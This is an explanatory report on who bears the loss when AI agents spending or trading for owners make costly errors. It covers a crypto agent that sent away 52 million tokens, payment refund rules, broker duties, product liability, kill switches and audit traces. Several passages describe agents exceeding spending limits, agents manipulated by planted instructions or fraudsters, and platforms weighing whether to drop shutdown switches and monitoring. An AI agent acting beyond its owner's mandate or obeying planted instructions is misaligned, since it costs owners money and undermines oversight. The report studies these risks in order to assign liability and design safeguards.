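Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, access to trading protocols and an account on X. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people begged for money, the agent would regularly buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and send it to them.

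On the day of the mistake, the agent had stopped working because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash could not reload the conversation and started a new one, so the agent lost everything it knew only from the old conversation. Pash told it to catch up by reading its past messages. It relearned from them its habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million tokens.

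A stranger then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency) for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 of the token and checked its balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens, mistook them for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

Pash first suspected that somebody had planted an instruction, but concluded that nobody had. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* explains the error differently, as a transfer of 52,439,000 tokens instead of 52,439. The smaller amount would have been worth about 250 dollars, close to the intended tip, so the two accounts roughly agree on the size of the agent's error. Pash's explanation is more convincing because it draws on the agent's own records.

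The size of the loss is also uncertain. Pash puts it at about $450,000, and the agent put it at about $250,000, according to Finder. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000, because there were few buyers. An owner who claimed such a loss from somebody else would have to justify a figure, and a court might well prefer one closer to what the tokens would have sold for.

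Legally, this loss was probably within the agent's mandate. Pash had told the agent to have fun and do whatever it wanted with the money. Finder reports an instruction to "make no mistakes", but that sets no limit on a gift. The agent was mistaken about its own balance, but it had followed its vague instructions as well as anyone could. A hard limit of 500 dollars per transfer would have blocked the gift whatever the agent believed about its balance.

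Many legal systems let people recover something they transferred by mistake, so Pash might have had a claim against the recipient. But the recipient had asked for a gift, which might weaken that claim. A court would also have to decide whether an owner who knew nothing of the transfer had made a mistake about it, a problem much like the one in *Quoine*. Pash describes no attempt to get the tokens back.

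Pash could be relaxed about the loss because the tokens had been a gift, and the publicity increased trading in the token, which earned the agent fees. By the end of the day the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what Pash had put in. An owner whose agent sent their savings to a stranger could not expect to recover the money this way.

### When a bank or card issuer must refund a payment

If an agent pays by card or bank transfer, the owner may have a right to a refund that no contract can remove. The right usually depends on whether the payment was unauthorised, and the definition of "unauthorised" varies by country and type of payment.

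| Rules | Main payments covered | Most a consumer normally loses to an unauthorised payment | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Debit cards, electronic transfers from bank accounts | 50 dollars if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, otherwise 500 | 60 days from the bank statement, after which losses on later payments have no cap |
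| US Regulation Z | Credit cards | 50 dollars | 60 days from the statement, for billing disputes |
| EU Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | Cards and bank transfers | 50 euros, but everything after gross negligence | 13 months |
| UK Payment Services Regulations 2017 | Cards and bank transfers | 35 pounds, but everything after gross negligence | 13 months |

#### Debit cards in the United States

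Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate a complaint, or 45 days if it credits the money in the meantime.

The definition has an exception for payments by anyone the consumer has given a card or login. These payments count as authorised, even if they exceed what the consumer allowed. In the official commentary's example, a relative or co-worker borrows a card and takes too much, and the consumer bears the whole loss. Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and considers the law between customers and their banks largely settled.

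A bank can't know what its customer privately agreed with somebody else. Without the exception, which may seem harsh, a customer could lend a card to a friend, share what the friend buys and then ask the bank for the money back.

The exception stops applying once the consumer tells the bank that the other person no longer has permission. Disconnecting the agent in its own app doesn't notify the bank, so an owner who discovers that an agent is overspending should also contact the bank. The owner then has a much stronger claim to a refund for any later payment the agent makes.

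Regulation E does not generally cover transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so it would not have helped with the overnight purchases.

#### Credit cards, wires and business accounts

Regulation Z protects owners slightly more. A credit card payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that has exceeded its instructions, but an owner could still win, particularly if the shop knew the agent's limits.

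A credit card customer can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the shop bears the loss in practice. Goodwin expects that some people who only dislike their agent's choice will claim they didn't accept the purchase or that the shop didn't deliver it as agreed. Shops that lose too many disputes face penalties or may lose the ability to take cards. Large shops can pass the risk by contract to the company that supplies the agent, but small ones usually can't.

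Businesses have less protection. Wires and commercial payment orders come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted. A bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure, such as a code or a digital signature. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. A company that lets its agent complete the procedure therefore gives up most of its chance of a refund.

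#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under PSD2 and the British regulations derived from it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the payer denies consenting, the bank has to prove otherwise, and a record that somebody used the right password isn't necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day.

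This looks better for owners than the American rule, since an owner who agreed to spend 200 euros has hardly consented to spending 900. But the bank will reply that the agent completed the agreed procedure with credentials its owner supplied. Customers must also take reasonable care of their credentials, and those who fail to do so deliberately or through gross negligence can lose the entire refund. A bank could argue that typing a password into an AI assistant is such a failure.

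The argument is weaker if the agent connects through a licensed payment initiation service, which makes payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. The law allows customers to use such services. If one of them makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants in a June discussion of agent payments, hosted by the Fintech Foundation and Vanderbilt Law School, suggested adapting this category to agents. This would help owners, because they could get their money back without first working out which company had made the mistake.

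European and British customers can also reclaim some payments they did authorise. If a customer did not approve the exact amount in advance, and the seller takes more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund. An unexpectedly high hotel bill is a typical case. This could help an owner whose agent let a shop fill in the amount later, but not one whose agent confirmed an exact price at the checkout.

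### An agent with a 200-dollar limit that spends 900

Suppose an American owner tells a shopping agent it can make purchases of up to $200, and the agent buys a coffee machine for $900. The shop delivers a working machine.

| How the agent pays | Likely position | What the owner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card number that the owner supplied | Authorised, because the owner handed over the means of payment | 900 dollars |
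| Credit card, and the shop knew nothing of the limit | Probably authorised, through apparent authority | 900 dollars |
| Credit card, and the agent had shown the shop the limit | Open to dispute; the owner has a good argument | 50 dollars at most, if the owner wins |
| Separate card on which the issuer enforces a 200-dollar limit | The issuer declines the payment | Nothing |
| USDC from a crypto wallet | Final once the blockchain records it | 900 dollars |

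The owner has the coffee machine and, if the shop accepts returns, could resolve the problem faster by returning it than by relying on any of these laws. But having the machine weakens the legal claim, because under Regulation E a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer benefited from it. If the owner wins a credit card dispute, the shop will expect the machine back.

The owner's instruction could also be ambiguous. If the agent had bought five things for 180 dollars each, it would also have spent 900 dollars while keeping each purchase under 200. The owner might have meant 200 dollars in total, but "purchases up to 200 dollars" can be read as a limit on each purchase. The bank, the shop and the agent's supplier could all reply that the agent had followed the instruction.

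At the other extreme, participants in the June discussion considered an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. Many owners would be glad of the purchase, and few would go to court over £2. But if a developer allows small excesses for the owner's convenience, the limit is no longer binding, and it is hard to say where between £202 and £900 the agent should have stopped. Asking the owner about the extra £2 would take almost no effort.

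#### What remains disputed

The American exception covers payments by a "person" to whom the consumer gave the card. An AI agent isn't a person, but an owner who argues that the exception therefore doesn't apply will probably lose. If a court treats the agent as only a tool, the consumer made the payment. If it decides that the company running the agent made the payment, that company is a person in law, and the consumer gave it the card.

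An owner has a better argument for a refund when the agent has passed the credential to another company's agent. Suppose the owner gives a card number to one company's agent, which passes it to a second company's agent, and the second agent spends the 900 dollars. The owner never gave the second company anything. A bank would say that the owner accepted this by using an agent that can delegate. Cahill notes that the traditional rules on sub-agents, the people a human agent appoints to help, don't fit software that creates its own helpers without asking.

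Fraud is the most important unsettled case because the sums can be large. Suppose a fake shop persuades the agent to buy something for 150 dollars, keeps the card number and later charges another 750. The bank would generally have to refund the later charge as ordinary card fraud, even though the agent gave the number away. It is less certain that the bank would have to refund the first 150 dollars, since the agent chose to make that payment.

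When a fraudster tricks an agent into sending a bank transfer, the owner's position resembles that of someone who sent money to a scammer. American law generally gives people who made such a transfer themselves no right to a refund. In the UK, banks have had to reimburse most consumers who did so since October 2024, up to £85,000 a claim, for domestic transfers through the main systems. But the UK scheme is for cases in which a fraudster deceived the customer. If the agent read the fraudulent message while its owner was asleep, a bank might refuse to pay because the owner was not deceived, even though the owner was no more careless than someone who believed a convincing phone call.

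One argument for extending the scheme to such owners is that the fraudster has taken the money in the same way and the banks are equally able to spot a suspicious recipient. The argument against is that owners would have less reason to choose an agent that resists manipulation, and everyone else would pay for their choice through bank charges. A compromise would be to refund only owners whose agents had a sensible limit that the bank could see.

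### New rules for agent payments

The European Union is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. It would give customers refunds when a fraudster tricks them by pretending to be their bank, which would again raise the question of whether tricking the agent counts. Its main rules apply only after a transition period, so for now owners must rely on PSD2.

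According to Clifford Chance, the UK Treasury has signalled that its forthcoming reform of payments law will address agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority is expected to add guidance. Participants in the June discussion saw no legally recognised framework yet for delegating the power to pay to an AI agent. They disagreed about how much that matters. Several thought that agents are a new version of an old problem and that a clear mandate would resolve most disputes about liability. Others doubted that consumers would understand the mandates they agreed to, especially mandates set in a conversation instead of a form.

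The card networks have moved faster than governments. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user allowed, and keep records. In the coffee machine example, a company that followed these rules should have blocked the 900-dollar payment, because it would have had to build the 200-dollar limit into its controls. If it failed to, Visa could fine it, but the fine would not refund the owner. Following the rules would not protect the company from the owner's claim if the agent still exceeded what the owner allowed.

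## When the platform, the developer or the administrators are liable

Outside the refund rules for payments, an owner who wants a company to cover an agent's losses needs a specific ground, such as a broken regulatory duty, carelessness, misleading promises or a defective product. Some regulators and claimants also argue that whoever controls a system should answer for what happens on it. None of this helps an owner whose agent followed its instructions and lost money because the price fell.

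### Duties that a contract can't remove

Robinhood's customers agree to bear the risk of whatever their agents do, but Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, the 1934 US law that governs brokers, voids any term that waives compliance with the Act or with SEC and FINRA rules. A broker covered by the market access rule therefore can't avoid it through a customer agreement.

A broker's duties are less clear when the customer brings the agent. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, explains that under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker recommending an investment needs a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest. This duty applies even if a language model produced the recommendation. But if a customer's own Claude picks a stock and the broker only carries out the order, the broker probably hasn't made a recommendation.

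A customer using the broker's own agent has a better argument. If a court or arbitrator agreed that the agent's choices were recommendations, the broker would have to show why each one suited that customer. Debevoise notes that a generic prompt would probably ignore a customer's tolerance for risk and need for cash. A broker would struggle to justify a trade that put a retired customer's entire $10,000 into one falling stock overnight.

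Even a clear breach doesn't automatically entitle the customer to compensation. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it said the rule gave customers no new right to sue. Most brokerage agreements require disputes to go to FINRA arbitration, where a customer can still cite the rule as evidence of what a careful broker would have done.

FINRA's guidance could be useful in the same way. Its oversight report for 2027 suggests that firms using AI agents establish clear shutdown authority, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of trading and payment systems. That is sensible for an agent that helps a broker's staff with paperwork, but it would rule out the main purpose of the agents that Robinhood offers its customers. A suggested practice is weaker evidence than a rule, but a broker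 with no way to stop its own agent would find it hard to explain why it had not followed the suggestion about shutdown authority.

Agent developers may have regulatory duties too. Debevoise writes that anyone who develops or operates a tool for placing other people's trades could count as a broker, depending on what the tool does. A developer that sells investment advice might have to register as an investment adviser. Failing to register would be serious for the developer, but the owner might recover little as a result. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court let clients cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover their fees, but not the value their investments had lost. An owner who paid $20 a month for the overnight agent might get the subscription back and still be short by $1,710.

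### Carelessness and misleading promises

To win a negligence claim, an owner has to show that a company owed a duty of care and caused the loss by breaching it. Courts in many places are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, especially when a contract governs the relationship. The contract will usually disclaim liability as well.

The owner's claim is probably strongest when a stop control fails. Suppose the owner of the overnight agent wakes at five past two, after seven purchases, and presses the disconnect button. The broker's system confirms the disconnection but doesn't apply it, and the agent makes the other thirteen purchases. Those cost 6,500 dollars, and at the same rate of loss the owner loses 1,170 dollars on them. The owner did what the broker asked customers to do, and only the broker could have made the button work. Liability for the first seven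 purchases is a separate question, because the agent made them before the owner pressed the button.

It is harder to prove that the developer should have built a check for repeated purchases. The owner would have to show that a careful developer would have included one, and there is little settled practice to compare with. That will change as more agents make the same mistake in public, and a developer who leaves out the check in 2028 will find it harder to claim that the need for it was unforeseeable.

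A company can also have to pay for misleading claims. Debevoise describes the SEC's case against BlueCrest Capital, an investment firm that did not disclose that an algorithm managed a significant part of its clients' money and performed worse than the firm's human traders. BlueCrest had mentioned only "quantitative strategies". In 2020 it agreed to pay $170 million, which went to the investors.

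The same reasoning could apply to controls. A platform that advertises a "maximum spend" when the maximum is only an instruction in the prompt has presented that instruction as a hard limit. An owner who relied on the advertisement and lost money when the agent exceeded the limit would have a good claim. Candid warnings make such claims harder, which is one reason platforms publish so many, but they don't help much if they are buried in the terms while the interface promises a maximum.

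### An unanswered letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, asked the SEC who is responsible for agents at brokers. Their letter contains thirteen questions (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Foster's press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists an eighth signatory, Brittany Pettersen. The members didn't name Robinhood but described disclaimers very like Robinhood's.

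Their most important question about brokers was whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent can "alter, limit, or absolve" any of the broker's obligations, including best interest, supervision, record-keeping and order handling. They also asked what liability the SEC thinks an AI developer bears when its agent trades for retail investors, when the developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the people who control an agent must act in the user's best interest. Finally, they asked whether the SEC has required safeguards such as funding limits and trade approvals, and whether Congress needs to give it more power.

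The members requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reported no public reply as of 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The signatories belong to the minority party and can't compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply privately, so the lack of a public reply doesn't necessarily mean the SEC is avoiding the subject.

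The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had addressed the subject six weeks before the letter, at an AI conference on 8 May. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules and said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. These were his personal views and do not bind the SEC.

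The principle is easy to apply to an agent that a broker builds and offers. As elmerdata.ai points out, it is much harder to apply when the broker provides the account, another company provides the agent and the customer connects them. The broker will argue that the customer deployed the tool, and the customer will argue that the broker built the connection, advertised it and earns money from the trading. Atkins's speech doesn't settle which of them is right, and the members were asking about that arrangement.

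#### Wallet software that doesn't count as a broker

The SEC's staff have been more specific about crypto. On 13 April 2026 they issued a statement on software that helps people trade from wallets they control themselves, reprinted in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026). The staff said they would not object if a provider of such software operated without registering as a broker-dealer, provided that it met certain conditions. Fallon, Wink and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces*, count twelve such conditions. The Block's *SEC weighs new rulemaking for onchain market structures and software applications* (2026) summarises the staff's view more broadly, saying that such interfaces would generally not be considered brokers.

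Most autonomous agents would fail the statement's conditions. It covers software that turns a user's choices into blockchain commands for trades the user initiates. The software must not recommend investments, hold the user's funds, route orders or exercise discretion over a trade. A wallet that lets an owner type "buy 100 dollars of this token" could qualify, but an agent that decides which token to buy could not, because it exercises discretion. The developer of an agent that doesn't qualify isn't automatically a broker, but doesn't have the staff's reassurance.

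The statement also covers only registration, and only crypto assets that are securities. A provider that meets all twelve conditions could still owe its users money for a careless bug. Atkins said in May that the SEC should revisit the definition of a broker and clarify how its laws apply to crypto vaults, but for now owners and developers have to work with the old definitions. Another senior official, Brian Daly, has called the liability and compliance questions raised by AI tools "solvable", according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*.

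### Whether an agent that loses money is a defective product

The European Union has replaced its 1985 law on defective products with new rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The new rules seem to help owners. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software, including software that runs in the cloud, is a product, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and no contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability.

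The directive also covers changing models, because a manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from later updates within its control. If a faulty component made the product defective, the injured person can claim from both the product's manufacturer and the component's supplier, which for an agent would be the developer and the model provider.

The directive's text doesn't support compensating owners when an agent loses their money, although some commentators have concluded that owners can use it this way. Article 6 allows compensation for only three kinds of damage: death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. The preamble states that "pure economic loss", which means losing money without any harm to a person or a thing, should not by itself trigger liability. The overnight agent's owner still has all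 the shares, undamaged, but they are worth less than the owner paid.

The exception for data could produce odd results. Suppose an agent clearing space on its owner's computer deletes the only copy of the private key to a wallet holding 5,000 euros. The directive covers all material losses that result from destroyed data, so the owner could argue that it covers the 5,000 euros. The owner might therefore have a better claim under the directive against this agent's developer than against the developer of an agent that gambled away the same sum. No court has ruled on this yet.

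A broker that merely allows outside agents to connect is also unlikely to be liable under the directive. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of someone else's component just by making the connection technically possible. Developers who give away open-source software outside any business activity are exempt.

The directive doesn't affect other kinds of claim, so an owner can still sue under national law for breach of contract or negligence. French courts readily compensate purely financial losses caused by someone's fault, while German courts generally do so only in special situations. In the United States, most states also exclude purely economic losses from product liability, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*.

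A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. National law would still have decided which kinds of loss were recoverable, so the directive could have covered trading losses in countries that compensate them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

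### Control over the code

On a blockchain there may be no broker or contract, so claimants and regulators look for whoever controls the system. Three American cases show how important control can be, although none involved an AI agent.

#### Ooki DAO

The company bZeroX ran smart contracts that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. It had administrator keys to the contracts, which let it change their code, pause trading and direct the funds they held. In August 2021 bZeroX transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote with tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleged that the founders expected this to put the system beyond the reach of regulators.

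The CFTC sued Ooki DAO itself for running an unregistered trading platform. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose, and could therefore be liable. *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (McGinley, 2023) reports a penalty of $643,542 and permanent bans on trading and registration.

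Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's allegations were true. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that the judgment therefore has limited force as a precedent. Members had good reason to stay away, since anyone who defended the DAO risked being treated as part of it. The CFTC argued that voting with a token made the holder a participant, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* finds it unclear whether the court meant to adopt that as the test for liability.

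The CFTC pointed to the administrator keys, but the violation was offering unregistered trading. A separate case about the same system, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, is closer to an owner's claim. In November 2021 a thief tricked one of the developers into revealing private keys and took about $55 million. Users sued for negligence, and in March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the claim proceed against some of the token holders, on the theory that the DAO was a partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all the debts. Somebody who votes on how to run a vault for trading agents may therefore risk losing much more than the price of a token.

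#### Risley v. Uniswap

Nessa Risley and other investors bought worthless "scam tokens" on Uniswap, the exchange that DX Terminal Pro's agents also used. They couldn't identify who had issued the tokens, so they sued the company that developed Uniswap, its founder and its investors. In 2023, Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed their federal securities claims in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*. She said no court had decided the question before, and compared the claims to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody had used it to rob a bank.

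Failla dismissed the remaining claims on 2 March 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims*. The developers could be liable for helping a fraud only if they actually knew of it and substantially assisted it. General warnings about scam tokens did not prove that the developers knew about these particular ones, and "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" did not count as assistance. The claim that the developers profited unfairly failed because the investors did not allege that they collected any fees in the relevant period.

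*Risley* helps a developer whose neutral exchange carries out an agent's bad trades, but it is less helpful to a company that runs the agents. The exchange in that case worked as designed and strangers misused it, whereas the company behind a faulty agent supplied the software that made the bad decision. A faulty agent is more like a self-driving car that runs a red light while its owner is asleep in the back. A company that charged a fee on each of the agent's mistaken trades would also find it harder to deny that it had profited.

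#### Van Loon v. Treasury

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change the main contracts. The Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it. Six users, including Joseph Van Loon, sued the department.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for the users. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block foreigners' property, and the court held that contracts nobody could change, own or keep others from using were not property. It distinguished these contracts from ones that somebody still controlled. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

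The judges were interpreting a sanctions law. Their ruling protected the contracts from sanctions because the developers had given up control of them, but it did not free people who write unchangeable code from liability. In August 2025, a jury found one of the developers, Roman Storm, guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

### Why an administrator might give up its kill switch

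These cases leave administrators with a dilemma, because the power to pause agents can prevent a great deal of harm but is also evidence that the platform controls the system. An owner who loses money will ask why the platform didn't use that power. A platform without it can truthfully reply that it could do nothing.

Monitoring creates a similar problem. If liability requires actual knowledge, as it did for the fraud claims in *Risley*, a platform that monitors for faulty agents collects evidence that could be used against it, which leaves it more exposed than a platform that doesn't monitor.

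Suppose a shutdown switch would prevent 1,000,000 dollars a year in losses to the agents' owners. The platform would spend 50,000 dollars a year staffing the switch and, because it had one, would be exposed to another 200,000 dollars a year in claims. A platform that considered only its own costs would give up the switch to save 250,000 dollars a year, even though the owners would lose 1,000,000 dollars a year as a result.

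American law has faced this problem before. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message because it moderated its message boards. A competitor that didn't moderate had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress saw that punishing services for moderating would discourage them from doing it, so in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

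#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour for kill switches would work in much the same way. The law would protect an administrator that paused an agent in good faith, even if the agent turned out to be sound, and would not treat the power to pause as proof of responsibility for the agent's trades. It could protect only pauses that follow published rules and that the administrator reviews within a set time. It should not cover selling an owner's holdings or reversing trades, which can do more damage and give the administrator more opportunity to favour itself.

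The SEC staff's statement on wallet software is also a kind of safe harbour, but it may discourage providers from blocking trades. One of its conditions is that the software exercises no control or discretion over a trade beyond the functions the staff describe. A provider that wanted to block a user's twentieth identical purchase would need legal advice on whether blocking counts as control.

Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) warns that a broad safe harbour would invite firms to deploy AI recklessly. Better Markets would accept only narrow safe harbours that firms earn through verifiable conduct. The same approach seems right for kill switches. An administrator that has a switch and ignores an alarm for three hours shouldn't get the same protection as one that stops an agent too soon.

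A safe harbour also removes only part of the platform's incentive to give up the switch. In the example, it would remove the 200,000 dollars in claims, but the switch would still cost 50,000 dollars a year and giving it up would still cost nothing. The platform would keep the switch only if owners were willing to pay for it or the law required it.

#### Liability for having no switch

The other reply is to make platforms liable for failing to keep a switch. If the platform in the example had to pay for the losses that a switch would have prevented, giving up the switch would cost it 1,000,000 dollars, so keeping it would be the obvious choice. Regulated firms already face similar requirements. European rules require trading firms to have a kill switch, and the American market access rule requires brokers to control their own risk checks.

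On a blockchain, such a rule would have to apply to the people who launch a system or give up the power to shut it down, because there may be nobody to sue afterwards. It would also have to allow for good reasons to give up that power. The theft from bZx's users happened because someone held keys that could be stolen and used to take their funds. A developer who destroys the administrator's keys removes that danger, and an owner might reasonably prefer a vault that nobody can interfere with.

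A fair test would be whether the developer replaced the switch with something that does the same job. A vault whose code limits each night's spending, and which the owner can pause alone, may be safer than one that depends on an administrator being awake. A developer who removed the switch from such a vault would have a good defence, unlike one who removed it from a vault with no other limits after lawyers had advised that keeping control was legally risky.

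### Making the cheapest preventer pay

Many economists would assign liability to whoever could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If that party has to pay for the losses, it will spend money on prevention whenever that is cheaper than paying compensation.

Suppose that 100,000 owners use the same developer's agent through the same broker. Each year, 1 per cent of them suffer the overnight error and lose 1,710 dollars, for a total of 1,710,000 dollars. Each party could do something about it, at these invented costs:

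| Who acts | Measure | Cost a year | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Each spends 15 minutes setting limits, worth 5 dollars | 500,000 dollars | 50%, or 855,000 dollars | 355,000 dollars |
| Agent developer | The agent asks before repeating a purchase | 100,000 dollars | 80%, or 1,368,000 dollars | 1,268,000 dollars |
| Broker | Holds repeated orders and handles the complaints | 300,000 dollars | 90%, or 1,539,000 dollars | 1,239,000 dollars |
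| Model provider | Trains the model to read such instructions better | 2,000,000 dollars | 30%, or 513,000 dollars | Minus 1,487,000 dollars |

The developer should pay for the losses in this example, although the broker's check would catch more errors. If the developer is liable, it will spend 100,000 dollars on its own check and pay 342,000 dollars for the errors that get through. That comes to 4.42 dollars per owner, which the developer can add to its price. The owners currently lose an average of 17.10 dollars each.

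Adding the broker's check would be barely worthwhile. If it caught 90 per cent of the remaining errors, it would prevent about 308,000 dollars of losses at a cost of 300,000 dollars. A rule that made everybody liable for everything could lead several companies to pay for much the same protection.

Most owners can't tell whether an agent has the check or whether it works, so a developer who leaves it out may not lose customers. Liability puts the cost on the developer, who does know. If owners could tell, they would pay a dollar more for an agent whose check saves 13.68 dollars a year, and in theory they could get the same result without a liability rule.

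The table is hard to fill in for real cases. In *The Regulatory Review*, Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the same principle in 2024 to argue against making AI providers liable. He was responding to a Senate bill that would have made them liable when people used their tools to break securities laws, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He argued that a user who knows what they are doing can get legal advice on that one activity, whereas a provider would have to guard against every possible violation. He also warned that people would sue providers because they are rich, even when somebody else was plainly at fault.

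That argument works well for the model provider in the table, whose model has thousands of uses besides trading. It works less well for a developer who sells a trading agent, because one fix protects every customer. Better Markets wants far more liability than Solowey does, but it also thinks the party best placed to prevent the harm should bear the cost. They disagree mainly about which party can prevent which harms. Better Markets would let a harmed consumer claim first from the institution that deployed the AI, which could then recover the money from the vendor or developer that introduced the defect.

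An owner who has lost 1,710 dollars can't afford to find out whether the prompt, the model or the connection was at fault, so it is more practical to claim first from the institution that deployed the agent. There is no such institution when a customer connects a home-made agent to a broker, because the customer has deployed it personally.

### The case for leaving losses with owners

Owners choose how much to risk and keep all the profits. If suppliers had to refund losses from misread instructions, some owners would give deliberately vague ones. Suppose an owner tells an agent to "be bold", and it makes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing 1,000 dollars. With no refund, the bet is worth nothing on average. If the owner can get the loss back by calling it an error, the same bet is worth an average of 500 dollars to the owner, and the supplier pays that amount on average.

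The easiest way for owners to protect themselves is to deposit less, which they can do without help from a developer or a court. Heavy liability could also drive small developers out of business and leave the market to a few large companies, which would make it more likely that thousands of agents fail in the same way at once.

These are good reasons to leave owners with market losses and the results of vague instructions. They don't apply to a loss that the owner could have avoided or reduced only by not using an agent. An owner can't make a disconnect button work, see that a "maximum" is only a sentence in a prompt, or know that the provider changed the model last night. Making suppliers pay in those cases wouldn't encourage owners to be careless, because their care would have made no difference.

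In the overnight example, the owner could have prevented the misreading by writing "once only", and the developer could have prevented it by making the agent ask. A court might divide the 1,710 dollar loss between them, as courts in many places do when both sides have been careless. An equal division would cost each of them 855 dollars and give the owner a reason to write clearer instructions and the developer a reason to make the agent check.

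## Proving what went wrong and paying for it

To divide the overnight loss of 1,710 dollars between the owner and the developer, a court would need to know what the owner wrote, what text the model received, and what happened to each order. The account statement shows only the twenty purchases. Running the agent again wouldn't prove what happened, because a language model may respond differently the next time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that a failing agent often appears to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results, so there may be no error message showing when the trouble began.

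The owner therefore needs a trace, a record that links the instruction to the agent's decision, the checks applied and the final transaction.

### What a trace has to contain

| Part of the trace | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| The mandate, with the time of every change | Whether the owner asked for this trade, and whether the instruction was still in force |
| The model's version and settings | Whether the provider had changed the model, and which other agents used it |
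| The inputs: the full prompt, prices, balances, messages and web pages | Whether the agent had correct information, and whether a stranger had planted an instruction |
| The decision | What the model chose to do |
| The checks and their results | Whether the hard limits worked |
| The transaction, with its price, fees and time | What the trade cost |
| Stop commands, with the times of sending, receipt and effect | Which losses came after the owner tried to stop the agent |

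Trout and colleagues note that a web page with a planted instruction may change or disappear before anyone investigates, so the agent's software has to save a copy of what it read.

DX Terminal Pro kept most of the records on this list. According to Barton and colleagues, for each call to the model, DXRG's software saved the prompt, the response, the model's reasoning, the proposed trade, the vault's holdings, the result of the checks and the outcome on the blockchain. The blockchain's dated record of owners' settings covered the mandate. It dated each command from its arrival, so an owner whose pause got stuck on the website would need other evidence of when they pressed the button.

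### One disputed sale

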